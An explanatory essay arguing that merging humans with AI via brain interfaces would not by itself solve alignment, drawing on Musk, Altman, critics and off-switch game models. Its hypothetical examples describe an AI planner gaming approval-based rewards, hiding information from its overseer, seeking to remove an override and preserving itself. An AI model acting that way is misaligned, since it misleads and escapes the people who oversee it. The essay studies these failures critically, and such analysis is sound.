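# Why merging with AI would not by itself solve alignment

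## What merging with AI means and what it is supposed to solve

Merging with AI is the proposal that people join themselves to artificial intelligence, through brain implants or some other close link, so that machines smarter than humans do not displace them. Its best-known proponents are Elon Musk, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Both men helped found OpenAI, and both have warned that advanced AI could go very badly for humanity. They propose merging as one response to that danger.

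A full merger would join a person and an AI system so closely that they act as one agent. Nobody has done this. Critics of the proposal mostly set aside whether it is possible and question what it would fix. They argue that an AI system with bad goals would not acquire better ones by being connected to a brain.

### The alignment problem

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue goals that its makers or humanity would endorse, even when nobody is checking. This is difficult because developers train modern systems instead of writing their goals directly. They repeatedly adjust a system toward outputs that score well on some measure, and they get whatever internal tendencies produce high scores.

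The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI, describes two ways this can go wrong. First, the measure may be a poor stand-in for what the developers want. In one experiment, AI systems trained on human feedback became better at convincing people that their answers were correct without producing more correct answers, because the feedback rewarded whatever looked right to the person grading. Second, the system may learn the wrong thing even when the measure is good. Suppose a program is trained to fetch a coin in a video game, and the coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level. The program may have learned either to fetch coins or to run right, and its scores will be the same in both cases until somebody moves the coin.

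A clever enough system might well understand what people meant, but that understanding would not give it a reason to act accordingly. A chess program searches for moves that lead to checkmate. If someone flips the sign on its scoring rule, the same search looks just as capably for the fastest way to lose. Intelligence in this sense is skill at reaching goals, whether good or bad. The limited evidence available does not suggest that the problem fades as systems become more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early findings that more capable systems are more likely to exploit flaws in the feedback they get.

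Instrumental goals are things an agent seeks because they help with almost any aim. A system that runs a warehouse and a system that proves theorems will both do better if they stay switched on, have plenty of computing power and can keep others from interfering. A system could therefore try to preserve itself even if no one designed it to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) cites a warning by Bengio and colleagues that self-preservation could emerge in this way and, together with misaligned goals, lead to an irreversible loss of human control. Experts disagree a good deal about how likely that is. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time.

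### The case for merging

The earliest full statement of the proposal comes from a September 2016 interview, *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* (Altman, 2016). Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, asked Musk what a good future with AI would look like. Musk first said that he was making a prediction and describing the best available alternative he could think of, not advocating it. People who quote him tend to drop this caveat. He worried mainly about who would control the technology. He thought a company might misuse a very powerful AI, or a dictator or a foreign intelligence agency might steal it. He therefore wanted AI spread widely, and gave that as the reason for creating OpenAI.

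Musk also proposed a "high bandwidth interface" to the cortex, the outer part of the brain that does much of a person's thinking. He argued that people already have a digital extension of themselves in their phones and computers, but the connection is slow. A faster one would make a person "an AI human symbiote." If anyone who wants this can have it, he said, "then we solve the control problem as well," because "we are the AI, collectively."

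The control problem usually means how to keep an AI system smarter than its makers from acting against them. Most of what Musk had said up to that point concerned a different danger, bad people in charge of AI. Giving AI to billions of people is a plausible way to keep one person from having too much of it, but a much less obvious way to deal with AI that has the wrong goals, since a billion copies of a system can all have the same fault.

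Musk addressed that second danger more directly in conversations with the blogger Tim Urban, who published them in 2017 in the Wait But Why essay *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*. Musk's argument depends on bandwidth, the amount of information that a connection carries per second. A person using a phone enters information with two thumbs, which is extremely slow by a computer's standards. If the link is that slow, Musk said, the AI will go its own way, and the more separate it is from people, "the more likely it is to turn on us." He asked how anyone could ensure that vastly smarter, separate AIs did not have "optimization functions" (roughly, goals) contrary to humanity's interests. His answer was to make the AI part of the person, as the brain's instinctive and reasoning parts already are. "It's not some thing that you offload to, it's you," he said. Urban took this to mean that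 a person whose AI had solved a problem would think "I got it," and would feel a disagreement with the AI as an inner debate. Urban admitted that he kept grasping this idea and then losing it.

Urban also explained why spreading AI across many people might make it safer. If everyone has superhuman powers, any one person will find it harder to do mass harm, and AI spread across millions of people will have varied goals, so a single failure will not destroy everything. This is probably the strongest part of the case for merging. It doesn't require any particular theory of the self, though it does depend on wide access and on timing. Musk told Urban that digital superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, should not get too far ahead of the brain interface.

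Urban objected that even with a far better link, a computer would still think vastly faster than a person. Musk conceded the point. "Does it solve all problems? No," he said, but he thought it a step in the right direction and asked why anyone would go in another. His 2017 claim was therefore weaker than the one he made in 2016: people joined to AI would be better off than people who stayed separate from it. A critic could refute the 2016 claim by finding a flaw in it, but refuting the later one requires comparing the two options.

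Altman argued for merging from a different starting point in his 2017 essay *The Merge*. He wrote that two species will come into conflict if both want something that only one can have, and that here the prize is to be the dominant species "on the planet and beyond." He concluded that a merge was probably the best-case scenario and that there should be "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else." But putting AI systems on the team would not make them care about people, and if they already cared, most of the alignment problem would be solved and the conflict need not arise. A defender could reply that a shared fate would lead them to care, as it sometimes does among people, and that an AI system that depends on its human partner has a reason to look after that partner. The defender would still have to show that the system would come to have those values.

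Neither man presented merging as the ideal. Musk had told Urban in 2015 that people should not build superintelligent AI at all, and turned to other plans once he decided that his warnings were having no effect. Altman thought that superhuman AI was bound to arrive unless humanity destroyed itself first. He guessed that people could either figure out a successful merge or serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade away. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.) For someone who holds that view, merging only has to be better than displacement, not better than a world without superhuman AI. *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, similarly argues that people will struggle to keep their collective grasp on the world without an "accelerated fusion of man and machine."

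Both founders have since shifted their emphasis. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), Musk now thinks humanity could count it a success to have launched a superintelligence that spreads beyond Earth, though he still warns about the risks. In November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that those limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. OpenAI also argues in its essay that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding, a point highlighted in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. This helps the case for merging,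 because making people more capable would narrow that gap. But the proposal requires safety methods to improve as well, and does not offer greater human ability as a substitute for them.

### Three senses of merging

Proponents use "merging" for at least three different arrangements, which is part of why the idea is hard to judge. Altman wrote that people might plug electrodes into their brains or might "just become really close friends with a chatbot."

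- **Close everyday use.** A person consults AI constantly and leans on it for decisions, through ordinary screens and speech. This is the sense in which Altman could say in 2017 that the merge had already begun.
- **A two-way neural link.** A device carries signals from the brain to an AI system and back again, much faster than typing or talking. The AI may still seem to the person like somebody else.
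- **AI as part of the person's own thinking.** The person no longer experiences the AI's contributions as coming from outside. This is what Musk meant by "it's you."

Musk's argument that a merged AI would have no "other" to turn on requires merging in at least the third sense. Most of the merging observable today is of the first sense, and Altman's own examples of it are not very reassuring. He wrote that phones tell people what to do, that feeds determine how they feel, and that he himself had "a very hard time resisting" the algorithms. In these examples people and software are close, but the software has much of the control.

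Uploading, in which a computer would run a copy of someone's mind, differs from merging because it would replace the biological person instead of joining anything to them. People often discuss the two together. In a critical essay, *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026) recalls that in 2016 Altman called uploading the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge and said he would love it.

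The second and third senses, at least as Musk describes them, call for a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that records brain activity for a computer to use, stimulates the brain, or both. Read access is such a device's ability to record neural activity, and write access is its ability to change it. Better BCIs could matter for AI risk in three ways, which are easy to run together:

1. Enhancement, which raises a person's own abilities, for instance by adding a new sense or improving memory.
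2. Merging, which joins the person to an AI system.
3. Aid to alignment research, where brain recordings help researchers to train safer AI. Someone who rates a system's answers gives it a thumbs up or down, while a recording might also show how strongly the person reacted and in what way.

Enhancement and merging would need both read and write access. The research use might need only read access, perhaps with equipment outside the skull, and it doesn't require the person and the AI to become one agent. Someone can therefore think brain interfaces are useful for alignment and still doubt that merging is.

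Present implants are a long way from any of this and mostly decode intended movement and speech. Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, is paralyzed from the neck down. Since January 2024, fine threads in his motor cortex have detected signals of intended movement, which let him steer a cursor. *The Merge*, Vance's magazine profile of Arbaugh, describes AI fused into his brain, which overstates what the device does. In October 2025 Neuralink also began a trial of an implant that turns thoughts into text for people with severe speech impairments, according to UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*. These devices read only a small part of the brain's activity, whereas a merger would have to read beliefs, plans and wishes, and change them as well.

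The companies developing the next generation of devices do not necessarily promise more safety. OpenAI has backed Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company that Altman co-founded. OpenAI's statement, *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), presented brain interfaces as a natural way to interact with AI but did not claim that they would align it. In the same statement, OpenAI expects fast interfaces to rely on AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. So even a device that only reads the brain would depend on an AI system to guess what the person wants.

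### The objection and the evidence on it

The objection has five parts.

1. The AI part of a merged pair still needs acceptable goals, and the connection does not supply them.
2. If the person and the AI want different things, the stronger part may steer the weaker one.
3. People whose abilities a merger has raised far above the normal human range may be dangerous themselves.
4. Somebody has to merge first, and may gain a large advantage over everyone who has not.
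5. AI systems joined to no one will still exist, and they may be faster or cheaper than the merged ones.

Some of these five points could be wrong even if the others are right. Rapid universal access, for example, would greatly weaken the fourth but would not affect the first. Even if all five are right, they don't show that merging is useless, and Musk's weaker claim could still be true if the alternatives were worse.

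Nearly all of the evidence is indirect, because no merger of the proposed kind exists to study. Researchers instead have partial likenesses: formal models of two agents who share decisions, experiments on people who think with AI assistants, implants that blend a patient's command with a machine's estimate, and patients whose wishes changed under brain stimulation. A study of chatbot users, for example, tests the slow connection that Musk complains about, so a defender of merging can fairly say that the results might not carry over to an AI that a person experiences as part of the self. But with no merger to study, the defender also has no evidence that the tighter connection would be any safer. The fifth part is the exception, because AI systems that are not joined to anyone are already in use and people can observe what they do.

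## The argument that the AI part still needs aligned goals

The central argument against merging as a solution to alignment is that linking an AI system to a brain cannot, by itself, change the system's goals.

In an imaginary case, Ruth manages a hospital and has an implant that connects her to an AI planning system. When she considers a problem, the system works out plans and sends them to her as thoughts. The implant records how strongly she approves of each plan, and the developers have trained the system to maximize this measured approval. Ruth wants patients to wait less time for surgery. The system could win her approval by finding a better schedule for the operating rooms, or by suggesting that patients who still need a scan go on a separate list, which makes the surgical list shorter although everyone waits as long as before. If Ruth doesn't notice that the waits are unchanged, she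 may well prefer the separate list to the better schedule, because it costs nothing and the numbers improve immediately.

Ruth has the fast connection that Musk asked for, and the system's plans feel like her own ideas. But the developers wanted good plans and rewarded approval instead, so the system produces plans that win approval, and it would propose the same trick if it sent her plans by email.

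### The argument in steps

The general argument runs as follows.

1. An AI system joined to a person influences what the pair does, and the system's goals shape that influence.
2. Before the link, those goals either are acceptable or are not.
3. If they are acceptable, the developers have already aligned the system by some other means, and the link did not do it.
4. If they are not, connecting the system to a brain does not correct them. It gives a system with bad goals a closer connection to a person.
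5. So joining an AI system to a person does not, by itself, align the system.

There is little to dispute about a system whose goals are already good. The pseudonymous writer niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, remarks that using a brain interface to align an AI system that is already aligned is trivial. A reader of that essay quoted a comment to the same effect by Carl Shulman, who studies risks from advanced AI. Shulman wrote that creating aligned AI in this way "basically requires having aligned AGI to link with, and so is superfluous." (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.)

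Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, also questioned whether a link would help with alignment. He argued that people should not give an AI system they do not trust read and write access to their brains, and that a system trying to help will understand them very well when they speak. He thought slow human thinking was a tighter limit than slow communication, which is roughly the opposite of Musk's diagnosis. In Ruth's case, a helpful planner would know that she cares about waiting times and not the length of a list, or it could ask her.

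This claim is stronger than the numbered argument and easier to dispute. Ruth might want a link to a helpful system for other reasons, such as keeping up with it. She also doesn't know in advance which kind of system she has, because a planner that cheats and one that schedules well might both send her pleasing plans for a year. Whoever installs the link would first have to find out what the system's goals are, which is a large part of the alignment problem.

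The claim that a connection does not correct bad goals needs more defense, because the connection carries information about the person. In an online discussion, *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?*, the questioner suggested that alignment is hard because AI models struggle to understand human values, and that access to brains might help them. Someone replied that the difficulty is instead "making cognition aimable at all," which means getting a system to pursue whatever goal its makers choose. If Ruth's planner knew more about her brain, it could predict more accurately which tricks she would overlook, but its training gives it no reason to use the information for her patients' benefit.

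Developers could instead use recordings of Ruth's brain to reward plans that serve her considered wishes rather than plans that win her momentary approval. If that worked, the data from the link would have helped to align the system. But the developers would still have had to work out which signals reflect her considered wishes, and to check that the system had learned to serve those wishes and not something else that happened to coincide with them during training.

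Goals can also be partly aligned, a case the numbered argument leaves out. A planner might serve Ruth well on most days and go wrong in small ways that she can correct if she notices them early. This may be the most realistic case, and a fast link could help a good deal with it. But that help depends on the system accepting her corrections and on her being able to recognize its errors, and the link guarantees neither.

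### Inside the body and inside the mind

Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, gave a shorter version of the argument in 2022, in a list of replies to common suggestions about AI safety. He wrote that an unaligned AI is just as unaligned inside a person's body as outside it, because values do not spread by "magical proximity." In his comparison, a cancer or a flu virus is no nicer than a tiger just because it is inside the body. Bensinger allowed that merging might be a fine idea, but denied that it could replace a solution to alignment.

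One commenter complained that he had answered the wrong proposal. People who want to merge want to join minds, with so much information passing between brain and computer that the resulting system contains a human mind. They do not think that putting an implant in a skull makes it benevolent. A tumor exchanges no thoughts with its host, so the comparison to a tumor does not address their proposal.

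The complaint is fair, and the commenter offered a better argument than Bensinger's. Human values are not spread through the whole brain, since a person can have a working mind and no sense of morality. A system made of several minds might therefore lack good values even if its human mind had them before the merger. The commenter concluded that people would have to study this strange new entity and perhaps align it, like any other new AI. Ruth's concern for her patients already competes with fatigue, ambition and the wish to please her board within one brain. The planner would add another influence, which would be aimed at her approval and more skillful than the rest.

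The commenter's argument shows that joining minds does not guarantee good values, but some ways of joining them might still preserve a person's values. In a survey of responses to AI risk, which a reader quoted in reply to niplav, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy imagined an artificial extension that uses the same basic architecture as the brain and gradually integrates with it. Someone who became more intelligent this way might stay roughly human-like and keep their original values. Connecting a brain to programs very unlike it could substantially change how the brain works, and Sotala and Yampolskiy thought that even smaller differences might lead to "cyborg values" distinct from ordinary human ones.

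A gradual extension is perhaps the most promising kind of merger, because the new part might have no goals until the person's brain shaped it. It is also very different from connecting a brain to a large AI system that a company has already trained for some other purpose.

### What a merger would consist of

Claims about merging with AI are hard to test without a clear account of what merging would involve. niplav searched for a written explanation, asked for one in two online communities and found nothing satisfactory. A reader then pointed to Urban's essay on Neuralink, but it did not convince niplav. Urban could mean that thoughts would pass between a person and an AI system, or only that human thinking would improve without any AI being involved. niplav claims no expertise in neuroscience or alignment, but the readers who replied did not give a clearer account either.

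niplav therefore worked out several designs that might count as merging. Each gives the human brain a different job, and each needs something from the AI system before it can work.

In the simplest design, the person provides the reward. The AI system presents possible outcomes, the person rates how desirable each one is, and the system searches for the most reliable way to reach the outcomes with the highest ratings. Ruth's planner is much like this, and its failure shows what the design needs. The system has to describe outcomes fully enough for the ratings to reflect what the person wants. Ruth would give a shorter list a high rating, but she would give it a low one if she were told that everyone would still wait as long as before. The system also has to aim at the outcome she rated, without trying to change her ratings. If it learned to aim at the ratings themselves, it could get higher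 ones by making her easier to please.

One could try to read a person's values directly from the brain instead of using the ratings. niplav doubts that the brain holds values in a form an AI system could use, with ultimate aims clearly separate from habits and from the means to those aims. Ruth, for example, wants a short list because a short list usually means quick treatment. If a device recorded the short list and the quick treatment as equally basic wishes, the system would count the trick with the lists as a partial success.

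The person could instead approve or reject the system's thinking as it happens. niplav has in mind an approval-directed system, which takes the actions it expects its overseer to approve of. With a fast link, Ruth might follow its reasoning in real time and notice when it turns from waiting times to the length of the list. She might even catch it hiding information in innocent-looking steps. This works only if the reasoning she sees is what produces the plans, and if her approvals don't teach the system to reason in ways that merely look acceptable to her. An honest planner would meet both conditions, but Ruth is watching this one because nobody knows whether it is honest.

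Another design has people take over some of the AI system's work entirely. If the system's long-term planning is the part most likely to go wrong, people with brain interfaces could do that planning and leave only short tasks to the AI. They could also do all the predicting of human behavior, so that the system would not need its own model of human beings. This seems safer than watching the system, because it would no longer have the dangerous ability. But the design needs an AI system whose long-term planning can be separated from the rest, and developers do not build today's large neural networks that way.

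The system would also have to stay harmless over many short tasks. Suppose Ruth decides what the hospital should look like in five years and the planner only draws up each day's lists. If it still earns her approval for those lists, it can repeat the trick with the scans every day without a long-term plan.

The person could also have an override that lets them replace the system's choices with their own. niplav mentions this option for completeness and notes that the system would have a strong incentive to remove the override. That conclusion depends on niplav's assumption throughout that AI systems are maximizers, which push some quantity as high as they can. A system with milder aims might tolerate an override. Even then, Ruth would never use it on a plan she liked, so it wouldn't protect her from mistakes she can't see, and training a system on her approval gives it practice at making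 those.

niplav thinks that most such proposals come down to faster interaction. Someone at a keyboard can already rate outcomes, check reasoning, make long-term plans and overrule decisions. A brain interface would let them do it faster, and the gain might not last. If the link makes Ruth twice as good at checking plans and the next version of the planner is twice as capable, she is back where she started.

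That arithmetic is only an illustration, and niplav concedes that a large enough difference in quantity can amount to a difference in quality. A faster person could matter a great deal, because some checks are useless if they come late. The claim that a brain interface offers no new kind of strategy is also a little too strong. Unlike a keyboard, an interface could record reactions that Ruth is unaware of, which may give developers something new to train on. It could also alter her neurons, but that mostly adds to the harm a badly aimed system could do to her.

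In Musk's version of merging, the AI's ideas would be the person's ideas. That would be more than fast interaction, but nobody has given a design for it. All the designs specific enough to examine need an AI system that already has some of the honesty or restraint that merging was meant to make unnecessary.

### An AI part without goals

A defender can reply that the AI part need not have any goals. A calculator has no goals to align, and a fast connection to the brain would not give it any. niplav lists several improvements of this kind. People might look up facts in the middle of a conversation, hold about eleven items in working memory instead of seven, send someone a whole mental model instead of explaining it, or leave simple mental tasks to a computer. An implant that worked out the waiting times for any schedule Ruth thought of would make her a better manager without having her approval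 as a goal.

The numbered argument fails against this proposal because it assumes that the AI part has goals, and here it has none. But the proposal would not achieve much of what Musk wanted. He was worried about vastly smarter AI systems, and a person who merges with a goal-free tool has not merged with one of them. Those systems would still exist, and it is unclear whether people with goal-free tools could compete with them.

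It can also be hard to tell whether a useful tool has goals. A calculator does one fixed thing, but an artificial memory has to select what to recall. If developers trained it on whether users liked the result, it would be more like Ruth's planner than a filing cabinet, and it might learn to recall her successes more readily than her failures.

One reader of Bensinger's list suggested a more careful arrangement. Developers would train an AI system only to simulate the results of possible actions accurately. The person's own judgments would filter the actions, and then the person would choose. Nothing in the simulator aims at approval. But Ruth can look at only a few of the millions of possible plans, so something has to narrow them down. If the system picks the plans that her brain will rate highest, it is searching for approval again, and the trick with the lists will rank near the top.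 The reader saw a related danger, that the system might show people something to fool them. So the reply works for simple tools but gets weaker as the tool does more of the choosing.

### An AI part that belongs to the person

Musk's remark that the AI would be "you" has respectable philosophical support. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a mind can extend beyond the skull. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who carries a notebook everywhere and writes down what he learns. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, much as someone else would recall it. Clark and Chalmers held that something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does work we would call thinking had it happened inside the head. They counted the notebook because Otto always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. He also accepted its contents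 at some earlier time, though they were less sure this was necessary.

If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, a planner linked to Ruth's cortex could be part of hers. A defender can then say that the numbered argument wrongly treats the planner as a second party whose goals may conflict with Ruth's, when the planner is part of Ruth.

Accepting all of this does not solve the problem. Suppose someone changes the museum's address in Otto's notebook, so that he goes to the wrong street. On Clark and Chalmers's view he now has a false belief, while other people would say that his notebook is inaccurate. Either way, he is no closer to the museum. Similarly, the trick with the lists would become Ruth's own bad idea, but her patients would wait as long as before.

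Otto's automatic trust in his notebook helps make it part of his mind. The same trust in Ruth would make the problem worse, because nothing would prompt her to check the AI part's plans. If an adviser suggested a plan, she would at least recognize it as a suggestion and could check it.

Clark and Chalmers also allowed that in an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's beliefs might do for the other what the notebook does for Otto. A husband who remembers everything for his wife could then be part of her extended mind while still having aims of his own. So even on their view, part of a person's mind can have aims that differ from the person's.

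Urban compared a disagreement with a merged AI to the struggle between wanting to work and wanting to procrastinate. He attributed the urge to procrastinate to the limbic system, a group of brain structures involved in emotion and drives. niplav objects that the limbic system is not an optimizer that has different goals from the cortex and is more intelligent than it. A person can plan around their own laziness by setting a deadline, but they could not easily plan around an AI part that plans better than they do.

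Even if the merged Ruth is a new person who endorses the plan, as a defender might say, it does not follow that nothing in her is misaligned. Alignment does not depend on her endorsement alone, and her patients would not endorse the trick with the lists.

### A shared fate

Altman hopes that a merge would put people and AI on one team, which implies that the AI part has goals. A defender of merging can add that if the AI system's future depends on the person's, the AI cannot gain at the person's expense.

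Depending on a person would change how an AI behaves. If Ruth's planner ran only on her implant and stopped for good when she died, and if it needed to keep running to earn approval, it would have a reason to keep her alive. That would be an improvement on an AI system that had no use for her. But the planner would need her only to be alive and approving. Whether she was free, well informed or right about her patients would matter to it only as far as it affected her approval. Similarly, a dairy farmer keeps his cows healthy because his income depends on them, but he does not run the farm according to their wishes.

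Bensinger's cancer comparison works better here than it does against the joining of minds. A cancer usually dies with its host, but it kills the host anyway. Unlike a tumor, a planning system could foresee this, but foresight would only lead it to preserve what it needs from Ruth, which is less than she would want it to preserve.

The fate may not be shared for long, either. Ruth has only one brain, but developers can copy her planner, store it and connect it to somebody else. To make the planner truly dependent on Ruth, they would have to ensure that a very capable system could never run anywhere else. A shared fate often leads people to cooperate, but those people usually already want many of the same things. Two business partners who dislike each other may still both want to feed their families. The developers would have to give the planner similar goals, which again requires solving the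 alignment problem.

### What merging could still contribute

Merging is therefore not enough to align an AI part that has its own goals, though it could still be useful. If the developers first got Ruth's planner to aim at shorter waits, the link could help it plan much better for her, and perhaps more safely, since she might notice its remaining errors sooner.

Some of the critics also see uses for brain interfaces. Shulman thought that enhancing human thinking on a large scale before AGI arrived could help with alignment, mainly because people would make better early decisions, including about how to align the first AGI systems. He also suggested that a mind-reading device might let American and Chinese leaders verify that they were telling each other the truth about an AGI treaty. niplav began as a skeptic but, after collecting the arguments, raised the estimated value of brain-interface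 research for alignment by a factor of about 1.5. niplav had not thought much about that number and still preferred other work, such as interpretability research, which tries to identify an AI model's representations and goals from its internal activity.

People who strongly favor upgrading the human mind can also accept this argument. *We have to Upgrade*, the post that Shulman was answering, argues that people have no good future unless they become superintelligent themselves. But it also calls for humans to stay in control of AI long enough to develop the upgrade, and it lists an AGI that stays aligned long enough to help with the science as one way to get there sooner. Its author guessed in 2023, with very wide margins, that the upgrade would take about 15 years and that human control would last about six. If those figures are anywhere near right, people will need some other way of keeping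 AI systems safe for years before a merger is available.

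## Models of which part's goals would govern

A person and the AI system joined to them form a coupled system, in which each part continuously affects what the other does. The system's governing goals are those that determine what it does when the two parts' goals conflict. A fault in the AI's goals would matter much less if the person's goals always governed.

Several mathematical models bear on which part's goals would govern a merged human and AI. Researchers developed them for robots, assistive devices and physical machinery, so they apply to a merged pair only by analogy. They are still useful because they make explicit what a weaker part needs to stay in charge.

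### The off-switch game

In one model, a capable machine has a reason to obey a less capable person. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that a person can switch off, but that can also disable the switch. The robot can take an action at once, announce the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either lets it proceed or switches it off. The action is worth U to the person, which may be negative, and switching off is worth zero. The robot's only aim is to make the outcome as good as possible for the person, but it does not know U.

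If the person always judges correctly, the robot loses nothing by waiting, because the person will allow a good action and stop a bad one, just as the robot would if it knew U. The robot therefore leaves the switch alone even when it is nearly certain that its action is good.

Real people make mistakes. Suppose, for now, that Ruth's planner shares her goals completely, and that she misjudges a plan with probability e, whatever the stakes. Let U+ be the size of the gain if the plan is good and U− the size of the loss if it is bad (each is zero in the other case), and let E[ ] stand for the average over everything the planner thinks possible. Its two main options are then worth:

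- Acting at once: E[U+] − E[U−]
- Deferring to Ruth: (1 − e) × E[U+] − e × E[U−]

Deferring is worth more when

(1 − e) × E[U−] > e × E[U+]

The left side is the harm Ruth prevents by stopping bad plans, and the right side is the good she loses by stopping good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more complicated model of human error, but this rule follows from their general equation when the error rate is constant.

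Suppose the planner thinks a new surgery schedule has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to Ruth and a 20% chance of being worth −10. The expected gain, E[U+], is 8 and the expected loss, E[U−], is 2. Acting at once is worth 6 on average and deferring is worth 8 − 10e, where e is Ruth's error rate, so the planner defers only if she errs less than 20% of the time. If the planner becomes 95% confident that the schedule is good for her, the expected gain and loss become 9.5 and 0.5, and it defers only if she errs less than 5% of the time. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, the planner defers only to someone less likely to be wrong than it is.

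So if Ruth errs 10% of the time, she is in charge when the planner is 80% confident but not when it is 95% confident, even though nobody's goals have changed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car should not give the toddler an off switch, because it has fairly good information about what it is supposed to do and the toddler would use the switch badly. A person joined to a far more capable AI might be in the toddler's position.

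The planner has more reason to defer to the person when the stakes are high. If the bad schedule were worth −30 instead of −10, the planner in the first case would defer to anyone who erred less than about 43% of the time. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' version, people also err less when more depends on the choice. That assumption fits someone who is careless about small matters, but not someone who approves a harmful plan because she can't see what is wrong with it, as Ruth did with the separate list.

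Developers might try to keep the planner permanently uncertain, so that it always consults Ruth. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is fallible, the AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine that overestimates its uncertainty is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of options it has. It would be better to improve Ruth's judgment, and a link might help with that. If it cut her error rate from 10% to 2%, the planner would again have reason to consult her when it was 95% confident, though not when it was 99% confident.

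### When the goals differ

All of this depends on the planner and Ruth sharing a goal, because the planner defers to her when her judgment helps it reach that goal. Suppose instead that training gave the planner the goal of a short surgical list, and that moving patients to a separate list is worth +10 to the planner and −10 to Ruth. If the planner acts at once, it gets 10. If it waits, it gets 10 only when Ruth approves the move by mistake, so waiting is worth 10e. Acting at once is therefore better for the planner unless Ruth is certain to make that mistake.

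The better Ruth's judgment is, the more readily a planner that shares her goals defers to her, but a planner with opposing goals has more to lose by consulting her because she would catch more of its tricks. Most real cases would probably fall somewhere between. The planner would still benefit from Ruth's veto to the extent that the plans she rejects are also bad by its own standard.

A planner meant to serve Ruth can also stop deferring to her because its developers made an error. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs cases in which mistakes in an AI's model of what is valuable remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) describes an extreme version, in which a robot disobeys even the first order it receives because none of the preferences it considers possible would make that order the best one. If the planner's developers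 had allowed only for preferences about cost and list length, and Ruth gave an order that shortened waits but raised costs and lengthened the list, the planner would treat her order as a mistake.

The off-switch game therefore explains how a weaker part could govern a stronger one that has the same goals, but not how the two come to share those goals. By the numbered argument, a link between the parts does not give them shared goals.

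### What each part knows

A neural link would also change what information Ruth and the planner have about each other, which affects deference even when their goals are the same. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extended the game to cases where each side has information the other lacks.

In one of their examples, a person wants an AI to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI knows whether the code it has obtained suits the old version or the new one. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values for both of them:

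| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0, where running unknown code loses 1 on average, and to agree on version 2.0, where it gains 2. The pair's average payoff is then 1. They can raise it to 1.75 if the AI runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code, because old code does little harm even on the wrong version. So the pair does best when the AI sometimes acts without asking, even though both want the same thing and the person reasons perfectly.

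Garber and colleagues also proved that if the AI knows everything relevant that the person knows, it never needs to wait. The more of Ruth's knowledge and wishes her planner could read from her brain, the less it would gain by asking her. This is harmless if the planner shares her goals and has read her correctly, since it will choose as she would. If it has misread her, the mistake may go unnoticed because the planner no longer stops to ask.

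The same theorem also gives some hope for merging. If the AI can tell a perfectly rational person everything it knows, the person can make every decision without making the outcome worse. A fast two-way link would achieve this only if Ruth could absorb everything the planner knew and reason about it without error. Partial progress doesn't reliably help. Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the person more information, or letting the two exchange a limited amount, makes the AI defer less.

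### Blending two commands

In the off-switch game, either the person or the machine makes the final decision. Many assistive devices instead combine a user's command with the machine's own estimate of what the user is trying to do, which engineers call shared control. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, gave a general formula for it:

action = (1 − a) × human command + a × machine estimate

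When a is 0, the person has full control, and when a is 1, the machine does. Suppose someone tells a robot arm to move 10 centimeters to the left, but the machine has inferred that they want a cup 10 centimeters to the right. If a is 0.2, the arm moves 6 centimeters left. If a is 0.8, it moves 6 centimeters right, and if a is 0.5, it doesn't move.

Dragan and Srinivasa proposed that a should depend on how confident the machine is in its estimate. In their experiment, confidence rose as the arm approached the object the machine had picked as the target. This is sensible because someone with a clumsy interface gets the most help when their intention seems clearest. But it also passes authority to the machine whenever it is confident, even if it is wrong. Their later paper, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), adds that a should also reflect how far the robot can rely on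 the user.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested two settings on eight students, who controlled a robot arm by moving their own. In the timid setting the machine never took over completely, while in the aggressive one it did so once its confidence passed a threshold. The aggressive setting was faster on hard tasks when the machine had the right target. When it had the wrong one, the students lost a lot of time, though they could regain control by fighting the arm, which lowered the machine's confidence. Dragan and Srinivasa calculated that the aggressive setting would be more efficient overall only if the machine was wrong less than 16% of the time.

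Some of the students followed the arm's motion without realizing they were not in control, because it was doing what they had intended. A study of eight students grasping objects is weak evidence about mergers. Still, a person may be unable to tell by introspection which part is governing until the two parts disagree.

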